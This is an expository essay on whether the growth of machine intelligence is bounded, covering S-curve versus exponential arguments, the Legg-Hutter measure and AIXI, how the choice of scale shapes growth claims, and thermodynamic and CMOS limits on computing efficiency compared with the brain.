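# Whether the growth of intelligence is limited, and what technology trends can show about future AI

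## The two objections and the growth curves behind them

Many forecasts of superintelligence (a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) start from a rising curve. The forecaster plots some measure of computing power or AI ability over time, sees that it has grown exponentially, by about the same proportion each year, and extends the curve past human level. Critics object that nothing grows forever, so machine intelligence must level off too, and that a curve through past data proves nothing about the future. The slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" combines both objections. A sigmoid, or S-curve, starts out almost exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

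The slogan appears mostly in online arguments. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it annoying but technically true. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *All exponentials are eventually S-curves*, the slogan's defender complains of seeing exponential charts every week that leave out the half of the model where growth ends. Most of the people arguing back agree that growth ends but doubt that anyone can say when. The best source for a detailed version of the objectors' case is *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (Hartmann, 2023), a post by a computational neuroscientist who admits to little experience with AI safety.

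### Where the forecasts come from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) made the argument that later writers build on. A machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also be better than people at designing machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. This loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement.

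Good's argument includes no trend line and doesn't explain how many times the loop can run. It assumes that a better design exists. If the first ultraintelligent machine were already at the limit of intelligence, the loop would stop there. Good thought it more likely than not that this machine would be built in the twentieth century. It wasn't, which counts against his forecast but not against the argument itself.

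Later arguments relied more on trend lines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and gave it a date. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described how the prediction might fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work that kept it rising.

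In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. The objection to extrapolation applies directly to Vinge and Kurzweil but mostly not to Good, because he bases his predicted explosion on what the machine can do rather than on any past rate of progress.

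### Four growth curves

Write $A$ for the growing quantity, $A_0$ for its starting value and $\dot{A}$ for the rate at which it grows. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how one equation from economics yields several kinds of growth:

$$\dot{A} = kA^r$$

Here $k$ is a constant, and the power $r$ sets how strongly the present size of $A$ feeds back into its growth.

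**Linear growth** is the case $r = 0$. $A$ grows by the same amount in every unit of time, whatever its size, so $A(t) = A_0 + kt$. For example, savings grow linearly if someone drops one coin into a jar every day.

**Exponential growth** is the case $r = 1$. The quantity grows by a constant proportion per unit of time, $A(t) = A_0e^{kt}$, so the doubling time is constant at $\ln 2 / k$. Kurzweil's example is the story of the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. He has about 4 billion grains halfway through the board and about 18 million trillion by the end.

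**Logistic growth**, the standard S-curve, needs an extra term. Take the exponential equation and subtract something that starts tiny and ends up dominant:

$$\dot{A} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

$K$ is the ceiling, and the solution is $A(t) = K / (1 + (K/A_0 - 1)e^{-kt})$. An epidemic shows why the equation has this form. Let $A$ be the number of people who have caught the disease so far and $K$ the whole population, and suppose for simplicity that everyone who catches it stays infectious. New cases depend on how many people can pass the disease on, which is $A$, and on the share of their contacts who have not had it yet, which is the bracket $(1 - A/K)$. Early on, the bracket is almost 1 and the epidemic looks exponential. When half the population has caught the disease, the bracket has fallen to one half and new cases per day peak. This is the inflection point,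 where the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten because fewer people are left to infect.

**Hyperbolic growth** is the case $r > 1$. With $r = 2$ the solution is $A(t) = A_0 / (1 - kA_0t)$, whose denominator reaches zero at a finite date, $t^* = 1/(kA_0)$. The formula reaches infinity at that date because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ord describes a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which computers speed up the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. World population is the everyday example. *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted it with a hyperbola that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The growth rate per person rose as the population grew.

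Every curve in the table starts at 1. The straight line adds 1 at each step, and the exponential doubles. Both logistic curves have the same growth constant as the exponential and differ from each other only in their ceilings. The hyperbola has $r = 2$ and $k = 0.1$.

| Curve | Step 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Exponential | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
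| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 1 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 72.1 | 83.8 | 91.2 |
| Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | 1 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 63.6 | 250 | 487 | 929 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | infinite |

The hyperbola stays below even the straight line until step 9, and it overtakes the exponential only in the last hundredth of a step before step 10. A slow start is therefore not evidence against hyperbolic growth. The "infinite" in the corner comes from the formula, and Ord says he is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use such models typically expect them to stop matching reality before $t^*$.

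### The limit objection

Set out in full, the argument from limits runs:

1. Every physical growth process has a ceiling.
2. The growth of machine intelligence is a physical process.
3. The ceiling on machine intelligence lies below superintelligence.

Therefore machine intelligence will not reach superintelligence. The argument is valid, and the slogan covers only its first line.

Most defenders of the forecasts accept both points. Some technologies have already hit a ceiling. One example, from the discussion of *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, is the speed at which people send information around the Earth, which reached the speed of light many decades ago and will not improve further. Kurzweil wrote that each way of building computers gives exponential growth only until it exhausts its potential, and he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. Ord quotes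 him elsewhere doubting that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. In a comment on Hartmann's post, Thomas Larsen agrees that the overall curve will probably be a sigmoid but expects it to top out "at far stronger than human level".

The remaining claim is about where the ceiling lies. People who repeat the slogan rarely say where, but Hartmann does, to his credit. He says that a limit reached only after AI has used up the resources of the universe would come too late to matter, and he gives five reasons for placing the real limit around the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude".

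- **Computing power.** Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is slowing. Intel's chief executive said in 2015 that the doubling took closer to two and a half years than two.
- **Algorithms.** The big savings come early. Sorting methods improved enormously between 1956 and 1959 and have improved only slightly since.
- **Data.** Language models need exponentially more text for each equal step in performance. If they have already read a tenth of all books and web pages (his guess), the other nine tenths won't buy much.
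- **Scientific progress.** New knowledge takes experiments, and experiments are slow. Simulation gets around this for chess and Go, where the simulated board is the whole world, but a simulation of anything else contains only what its builders already knew.
- **Predictability.** Small differences grow in complex systems, so a machine a thousand times smarter than a person would still lose track of the weather after a few days.

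Hartmann himself calls some of these reasons hand-wavy. Even if they all hold, they would show different things. Those about computing power, algorithms and data concern the inputs to present methods. Larsen replied that only one specific kind of algorithm needs so much data, and that humans learn from far less text, so better algorithms are possible. Hartmann conceded that the algorithm argument was his weakest and that somebody would probably find a method that needs less data. He fell back on the arguments that experiments are slow and the world is unpredictable. But slow experiments limit how fast knowledge grows, not the level it can reach. Chaos in the weather limits every forecaster, but it gives no reason to think the best human forecasters are already close to the bound.

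Hartmann's ceiling may also be too high to support his objection. He concludes that AI could at most match a very, very intelligent human who somehow keeps all of human knowledge in their head. No such person has ever lived, and a machine like that would beat every specialist at combining fields and might well count as a superintelligence. His post argues most directly that AI won't overpower humanity overnight, and one can accept that and still expect superintelligence after a slower climb.

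The claim that growth is bounded is therefore different from the claim that it will stop soon. Both logistic curves in the table are bounded, but at step 10 one has nearly stopped at 91, while the other is at 929 and still growing by about 90% per step. To show that growth will stop soon, an objector who has established that a ceiling exists also needs its value, the current level, and the speed of approach.

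The arithmetic partly supports the objector. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point after $\log_2(K/A_0 - 1)$ of the initial doubling times, which is 6.6 for a ceiling 100 times the starting value, 13.3 for 10,000 times, and only about 40 for a trillion times. As a commenter in the LessWrong thread noticed, exponential growth quickly uses up even enormous room, so a distant ceiling doesn't justify extending an exponential for centuries. But in the trillion-fold case, the quantity would already be some 500 billion times its starting value by the fortieth doubling time. The objector can reasonably expect growth to start slowing fairly early, but the objection requires it to start slowing at a low level.

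### The extrapolation objection

The complaint about extrapolation has its own premises:

1. The same past data fit several curves that later diverge.
2. Nothing besides the past data supports the continuation of the trend.

Therefore the forecast is unsupported. This conclusion is weaker than that of the limit objection. An unsupported forecast can still come true.

The first premise is correct, and the table illustrates it. At step 2 the exponential stands at 4 and the logistic curves at 3.9 and 4.0, so a small measurement error would hide the difference. By step 10 the values are 1,024, 91 and 929. Von Foerster's hyperbola shows the same problem with real data. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the fit used 24 estimates of world population between the years 0 and 1958, and in 1994 the population was higher than the formula predicted. *End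 of the world in 2026?* reports that population departed from the formula around 2000, and that a hyperbola with its doomsday near 2100 also gives a reasonably good fit. The extrapolation therefore held for more than three decades before it failed, and the data could not fix the date at which the formula reaches infinity to within seventy years.

The objection that "curves prove nothing" counts against predicting a plateau as much as against predicting continued growth. If early data can't show whether a curve is exponential or S-shaped, they can't show whether its ceiling is low or high either, so a forecast that AI will flatten out next year is as much an extrapolation as a forecast that it won't. Neither side knows the later course of the curve.

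The second premise is the one to dispute, because people sometimes know more than the data points show. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can say roughly where the curve will turn before it does. Test scores are a simpler case. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that many measures of AI performance are percentages, so an exponential fitted to them must fail at 100%, whatever the data look like. But this limit on scores doesn't tell us how the ability itself will grow, since a student who gets full marks may be able to pass a harder exam.

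For AI in general, then, both sides need to explain what drives the growth and what could stop it. One participant in the LessWrong thread had bet the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo 250 dollars that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete will grow more slowly than an exponential. He wrote that he expected the sigmoid to level off soon for a long list of concrete reasons specific to this case, not because he had fitted a sigmoid.

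## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can have a maximum

To show that machine intelligence will level off soon, an objector needs to know its ceiling, its current level and how fast it is approaching that ceiling. All three require a unit, but intelligence has no agreed one, unlike population, which we can measure by counting people. The claims that intelligence is bounded and that it is growing exponentially can each be true on one reasonable scale and false on another, even if both scales rank every person and machine in the same order.

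### A score between 0 and 1

The most fully worked-out scale comes from the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007). *Universal Intelligence* defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a program or a person. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, such as a game. With each observation, the environment also sends a number called the reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

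One example is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player wins a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. This wins half the rounds on average, and no strategy does better. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

To get a single number, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

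$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and every extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. The justification for this weighting is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. They count 10 as the correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

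Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, scores very low on this scale because it is superb in one environment and useless in the rest. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher.

A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives simpler ones more weight, works through all possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment, and the search through possible futures would be infeasible anyway.

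AIXI is the best possible agent only on average over everything that might be true, so it can still make fatal mistakes. In another example, a questioner points to twenty ten-dollar notes in turn and hands each one over if the player says yes, but he shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A sensible player says yes and dies, while a dim one who has missed the pattern might survive.

So intelligence has a maximum on this scale, but much of that comes from how Legg and Hutter defined the scale. They require that no environment give a total reward of more than 1, partly to keep the sums finite, and the weights also add up to no more than 1. Whatever minds are like, the score therefore can't exceed 1.

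The weighting also hides differences between highly intelligent agents. *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, a 2019 critique of the measure, points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet the score depends almost entirely on those that need 100 or fewer. Two agents could therefore perform very differently in complex environments and still get nearly the same score. Someone could instead rate each agent by the most complex environment it can learn to exploit, measured by the length of the environment's description. That scale has no maximum, because descriptions can be any length.

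The weights are open to dispute. Program length depends on the machine that runs the program, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They expected the choice of machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that an unlucky or adversarial choice makes AIXI misbehave drastically, and they called Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and decision making but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.

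These criticisms do not remove the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that, for any given weighting, scores lie between a lowest and a highest value, and the agent that is optimal for that weighting gets the highest. But a different agent can get the highest score under a different weighting.

### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the real world

Hutter (2012) wrote in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that, at face value, a maximum level of intelligence makes an intelligence explosion impossible. He then worked through some simple cases to see whether that holds.

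Suppose the world consisted of nothing but tic-tac-toe. A program can easily learn a perfect strategy by playing against itself, and nobody can play more intelligently than that, even with a faster computer. In this world, intelligence would have a maximum, and the limit objection would be correct.

Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. This calculation is infeasible, so players can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter adds that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player, and that it is easy to design a game that couldn't be played perfectly even with the resources of the whole accessible universe.

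The real world is much richer than chess, perhaps without limit. Hutter therefore thinks intelligence there may have no maximum, though he admits the argument is hard to make rigorous. Even if AIXI does mark the maximum, machines we can build could approach its score but never match it, as in chess.

A mathematical maximum therefore supports the objection less than it seems to, because its existence doesn't show how close humans are to it. A child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but no human champion plays chess perfectly. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top of the scale of general intelligence, but he can't rule it out. The proof that AIXI is optimal doesn't settle this, because it would be equally valid whether the best humans scored 90% of the maximum or a billionth of it.

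### The same progress on different scales

Hutter also shows how easily a bounded score becomes an unbounded one. Suppose perfect chess has a score of $I = 1$ and a program's score at time $t$ is $t$, so that it improves steadily and reaches perfection at $t = 1$. If the score is instead defined as $1/(1 - I)$, the program scores 2 at $I = 0.5$, 10 at $I = 0.9$, 1,000 at $I = 0.999$, and infinity at $t = 1$. The new scale produces a singularity even though the program plays the same moves.

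Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because a gain of 0.001 is tiny anywhere on it, and perfect play doesn't seem infinitely better than very good play. But he notes that when near-perfect agents compete, a tiny lead can decide who survives, much as split seconds decide a race.

His formula also has a practical use, because if $I$ is the share of tasks that a machine completes correctly, then $1/(1 - I)$ is the average number of tasks per failure. Ord makes the same point with a standard engineering measure, the mean time between failures. When accuracy reaches 100%, this measure becomes infinite, but the machine has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. He compares this to the black hole that Karl Schwarzschild described in 1916. The equations gave an infinity at the edge of the hole, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the choice of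 coordinates.

Which scale is more useful depends on the job. On a quiz, a machine that gets 99.9% of answers right is barely better than one that gets 99%. But suppose a job has 1,000 steps, every step must go right, and errors are independent. The 99.9% machine then finishes about 37% of the time, and the 99% machine about once in 23,000 attempts. Ord says that the time horizon used by the research organisation METR, the length of task an AI system completes half the time, behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. Even an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability only on the kinds of task in the test.

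Chess ratings show that the shape of a curve depends on the scale as well. The Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, with some constants added. If one player is ten times as strong as another on the basic measure, the odds are ten to one in that player's favour and the Elo gap is 400 points. Suppose that a program starts 800 points below a fixed opponent and gains 400 points every ten years. Counting a draw as half a point, its progress looks like this:

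| Year | Elo gap to the opponent | Odds against the opponent | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 30 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 40 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

The Elo gap changes linearly, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of points follows an S-curve that inflects in year 20. Ord criticizes papers that describe chess progress as only linear, since they could equally well have called it exponential. The same problem applies to people who see an S-curve like the one in the last column and conclude that progress is over, since the Elo gap keeps changing at the same rate.

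The logistic curve behaves this way in general. Take a quantity $A$ with ceiling $K$, and divide the part already reached by the part still missing:

$$\frac{A}{K - A} = \frac{A_0}{K - A_0}\, e^{kt}$$

This ratio grows exponentially forever. So even if every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, every logistic sigmoid is also an exponential on another scale. In an epidemic, we care about the number of people infected, and rescaling doesn't raise the limit on that number. For intelligence, nobody has shown which measure in the table we should care about.

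The program catches up with its opponent in year 20 whichever column's scale we use. Any rescaling that keeps the order preserves who is ahead, whether a system is improving, when a machine overtakes a person, and whether a best possible agent exists. It doesn't preserve doubling times, inflection points, statements like "twice as intelligent", or the difference between linear and exponential growth.

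Diminishing returns can also disappear when the measure changes. In one of Ord's examples, a measure rises as $t^{10}$, so its gains grow over time, while its logarithm rises as $10 \log t$, so its gains shrink.

If a quantity grows to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Switching between the two therefore can't create or remove the infinity, but switching to a percentage can remove it.

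An exponential trend in computing power doesn't show that intelligence has grown exponentially. Forecasters of superintelligence don't need to show that it has, because superintelligence means surpassing the best humans by a wide margin, and whether a system surpasses them doesn't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. But forecasters do need a reason to think that a particular amount of computing power, or a particular score, corresponds to surpassing the best humans.

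### Whether there is a single scale

So far the argument has assumed that we can at least rank agents from less to more intelligent. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview by Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane treats the very idea of intelligence as problematic. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* criticizes a formula from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. On that formula, intelligence rises in a straight line when resources grow exponentially. A straight line is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, and the essay argues that nobody has justified that assumption.

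The criticism of Altman's formula is fair, but it also weakens the objection that intelligence has a limit, because something that isn't a quantity can't have a maximum. It is less of a problem for the idea of superintelligence, which doesn't need a single scale. One can compare a system separately with the best mathematicians, the best lawyers and the best chip designers. "Far exceeds" requires a measure of the margin in each field, but not a combined score.

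François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks most scales of intelligence measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. A system that has practised a task a million times may be very skilled at it without being very intelligent.

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles test this, and the latest version includes efficiency in the score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the number of actions a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen with the number that people need. Whether intelligence is defined as performance or efficiency can make a large difference to how systems compare. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

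Legg and Hutter had already rejected computational efficiency as part of the definition. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Their measure does reward agents that learn quickly from little data. But unlike Chollet's, it doesn't adjust for what an agent knew at the start, so built-in knowledge can raise the score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different concern, that a benchmark tied so closely to one type of abstract puzzle may mostly measure aptitude for that type.

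Chollet's definition leads him to a version of the limit objection. He calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" in a post that Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and mostly disputes. Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than building a tower higher, since at some point the ball is so round that further work hardly matters.

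A limit on learning efficiency is plausible. If a puzzle takes at least 20 moves, nobody can solve it in 19. But a system that learned as efficiently as possible from each example could still become more skilled by studying more examples, just as people can get more power from engines of maximum efficiency by building bigger ones or burning more fuel. Chollet's argument also assumes that human intelligence is already close to the limit, which his definition doesn't establish.

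### Speed, copies and quality of thought

Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources. He imagines a simulated world of people running on faster and faster hardware. If everything in the simulation speeds up together, the inhabitants notice no change unless they can see the outside world, which seems to slow down. They do more thinking per year of our time, but the quality of their thinking doesn't improve.

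The result changes if the inhabitants speed up but their surroundings don't. They have more time to think between observations, which should improve their decisions. But they also get less new information per hour of thought, which may limit how much the extra time helps.

Adding more inhabitants doesn't make any one of them more intelligent. A group can be more intelligent than its members, as ant colonies seem to be, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and its quality.

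Some models of explosive AI progress describe growth in the amount of thinking rather than in its quality. Ord describes one by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which AI systems already do research as well as humans and then become cheaper and cheaper to run. He says this isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion and suggests calling it a "labour explosion".

Speed and quality are hard to separate, however, because many programs give better answers the longer they run. A chess program on a faster computer, for example, looks further ahead and plays better moves. In tic-tac-toe, extra speed doesn't help once play is perfect. Hutter says that on realistic learning problems, many methods level off short of the best answer no matter how much computing they get. A dog wouldn't prove any theorems even if it had a century, though a mathematician with a century to work would probably prove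 harder theorems than one with a year.

A ceiling on the quality of thought would therefore leave a lot of room for growth. Hutter considers the case in which intelligence has an upper bound and humans are already fairly close to it. People could then record a much faster machine society, play the recording in slow motion and understand what was going on. They would still fall further behind every day, because the machines would do centuries of work while people watched. A low ceiling would rule out minds that humans can't comprehend, but it wouldn't stop a large and fast machine workforce from doing more research than all human scientists combined. The available matter and energy would limit the workforce's speed and size.

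## Physical limits on computation and the distance to them

Physicists can calculate how much computing a kilogram of matter or a joule of energy allows, so this part of the limit objection comes with numbers. But matter and energy set only one kind of ceiling, and AI may well meet another first. Ord lists six, roughly from the most remote to the nearest:

1. Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn about the world, can't predict a chaotic system far ahead, and can lose an unbalanced game, such as chess without a queen.
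2. Intelligence per unit of resource. With the best possible hardware and algorithms, a system still has only the matter and energy within reach. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow, because the volume within reach grows only with the cube of the travel time.
3. The hardware paradigm. A technological paradigm is one way of doing a job, such as vacuum tubes or silicon chips. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
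4. The algorithmic paradigm. In the same way, the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the same computing power.
5. Training data. People have never written down much of what they know, and a very intelligent system could still lack the data to learn some skills.
6. Earlier limits. The AI that starts the process may have shortcomings that stall it before any of the other ceilings matter.

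Growth stops at the first limit it reaches. If silicon could no longer be improved and nobody had a replacement, growth would stop even though the laws of physics allow something a million times better. Engineers can get past the limits of silicon by switching to another technology, but they can't get past the laws of physics. Much of the disagreement comes from people talking about different limits. Hartmann argues from the slowing of Moore's law, which is a limit of the hardware paradigm, while Kurzweil's reply to the critics is about the total supply of matter and energy.

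### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information:

$$E \geq k_B T \ln 2$$

$T$ is the temperature in kelvins and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum energy per erasure is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so one joule is enough for at most $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ erasures.

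*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains why erasing a bit can produce heat. Under the basic laws of motion, two different states of a closed system never become the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before, so the information about its earlier value must go somewhere else. It can go into another bit, in which case the computer has only moved it, or into the random motion of molecules, where it becomes heat.

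The bound depends on temperature. A computer at 3 kelvins could erase bits with a hundredth of the energy needed at room temperature, but it would lose that saving if it had to pump its heat into a warm room. The bound also applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate returns 1 only if both input bits are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A NOT gate loses no information, because its output determines its input.

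In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can perform any calculation using only steps that lose no information. Such "reversible computing" has no minimum energy requirement in principle. But real machines make errors, and correcting an error means erasing bits, which uses energy. *Energetics of the brain and AI* concludes that computing will stay energy-intensive in the present era unless people use extremely slow and cold machines.

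### From a current chip to the Landauer limit

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, gives figures for Nvidia's Rubin, the AI chip that enters volume production this year. It performs about $5 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second on 4-bit numbers and draws roughly 2,000 watts. One operation therefore costs

$$\frac{2{,}000}{5 \times 10^{16}} = 4 \times 10^{-14} \text{ joules,}$$

which is 14 million times the cost of erasing one bit at the Landauer limit. Since $\log_2(14{,}000{,}000) \approx 23.7$, the gap is a little under 24 doublings of efficiency.

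This comparison isn't quite fair, because one arithmetic operation can erase several bits. If a chip multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result, it must lose at least eight of the sixteen input bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research group, rounds this up to ten erasures per operation to allow for intermediate steps. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) gives the general rule that the minimum energy needed to overwrite a memory depends on how much information about its old contents is missing from the new ones, and is zero if none is missing. Real circuits lose far more information than a count of input and output bits suggests, because each AND gate inside the multiplier also loses some.

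If each operation takes ten erasures, the gap for Rubin shrinks to about 20 doublings. But Rubin's numbers are the manufacturer's peak figures. Sharma assumes about $10^{12}$ operations per joule for real workloads, because moving data, cooling and idle time all use energy. At that efficiency, the gap is about 25 doublings.

These estimates of the chip's efficiency differ by a factor of 25, but that changes the number of doublings left before the limit by only about five. A ceiling a thousand times higher would add only about ten more, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that the energy efficiency of computing has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that pace, chips would reach the Landauer limit in 55 to 70 years, and a ceiling a thousand times higher would add 27 years. Even a rough estimate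 of the physical ceiling is therefore enough to show that steady exponential growth in efficiency can't last for centuries, and that the Landauer limit alone won't stop it in the next decade.

### How much room silicon has left

Chips will probably reach the limits of CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all processors, long before they reach Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues estimate the CMOS limits by looking at three ways a chip loses energy: switching its transistors, charging the wires between them, and leaking current through idle transistors.

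The estimate for transistors starts from the Landauer limit and raises it 10 to 100 times, because a bit stored with energy at the limit wouldn't be reliable. Including earlier estimates, the range is $3 \times 10^{-20}$ to $10^{-18}$ joules per switch. One 4-bit operation needs an estimated 30 to 3,000 switches. The low figure comes from a bare multiplication circuit of about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any one time. The high figure allows for the control circuits that real chips need.

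Wires lower the limit further. A centimetre of wire takes about as much charge at a given voltage as it did one or two decades ago, even though transistors have shrunk. Spacing the wires further apart would reduce the charge needed, but it would make the chip bigger, and signals have little time to cross it. At the clock speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2023-era AI chip, light travels only 16 centimetres per cycle.

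Their combined estimate is $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. Reaching it would take 7.6 doublings, or about 21 years at the recent pace. For transistor switching alone, the highest figure is more than 3,000 times the lowest, so the true ceiling could easily be several doublings away from their central value. The estimate also excludes reversible chips and any technology that might replace CMOS.

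Newer work hasn't replaced this estimate. Forethought reuses the factor of 200 and estimates that energy efficiency could improve about 3 million times, or 21.5 doublings, before reaching the Landauer limit. Most of that improvement is therefore beyond the reach of today's kind of chip. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains why the Landauer limit is hard to approach with any technology. Making operations faster and more reliable takes more energy, typically by many orders of magnitude.

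### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but how much computing it does is much less certain. Sharma reports estimates from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. The low end includes only the signals that cross synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Higher estimates also include the processing inside each cell's branches and the slower chemical signals.

Dividing the brain's estimated operations per second by its 20 watts gives $5 \times 10^{13}$ to $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule. That makes the brain 50 to 5,000 times as efficient as an AI chip on Sharma's figure for real workloads, but only 2 to 200 times as efficient on Rubin's peak figure. Ho and colleagues calculate a ceiling for silicon close to the top of the brain's range, so silicon might eventually match the brain's efficiency but probably wouldn't beat it by much if the high estimate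 for the brain is right.

The brain's efficiency alone doesn't show that the ceiling on AI is near human level, because an AI system can use far more than the brain's 20 watts. At $10^{12}$ operations per joule, a data centre that uses a gigawatt performs $10^{21}$ operations per second, equal to ten thousand to a million brains. This comparison covers only raw processing, and Sharma warns that it doesn't mean that many chips would reproduce a human mind.

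The brain isn't at the physical limit either. With ten erasures per operation, it is still 13 to 19 doublings above the Landauer minimum.

### Limits on speed and memory

Landauer's limit concerns heat. Other limits follow from quantum mechanics and relativity, and they apply to reversible computers too.

A computer performs an operation by moving from one distinguishable physical state to another, and the more energy it has, the faster it can do this. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, states the maximum for a system with energy $E$ above its lowest state:

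$$\text{operations per second} \leq \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

Here $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, $1.05 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. To find the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer, Lloyd supposes that it uses all the energy in its mass, $E = mc^2 = 9 \times 10^{16}$ joules. The formula then gives a maximum of $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't change the total, because each one gets less energy and runs more slowly.

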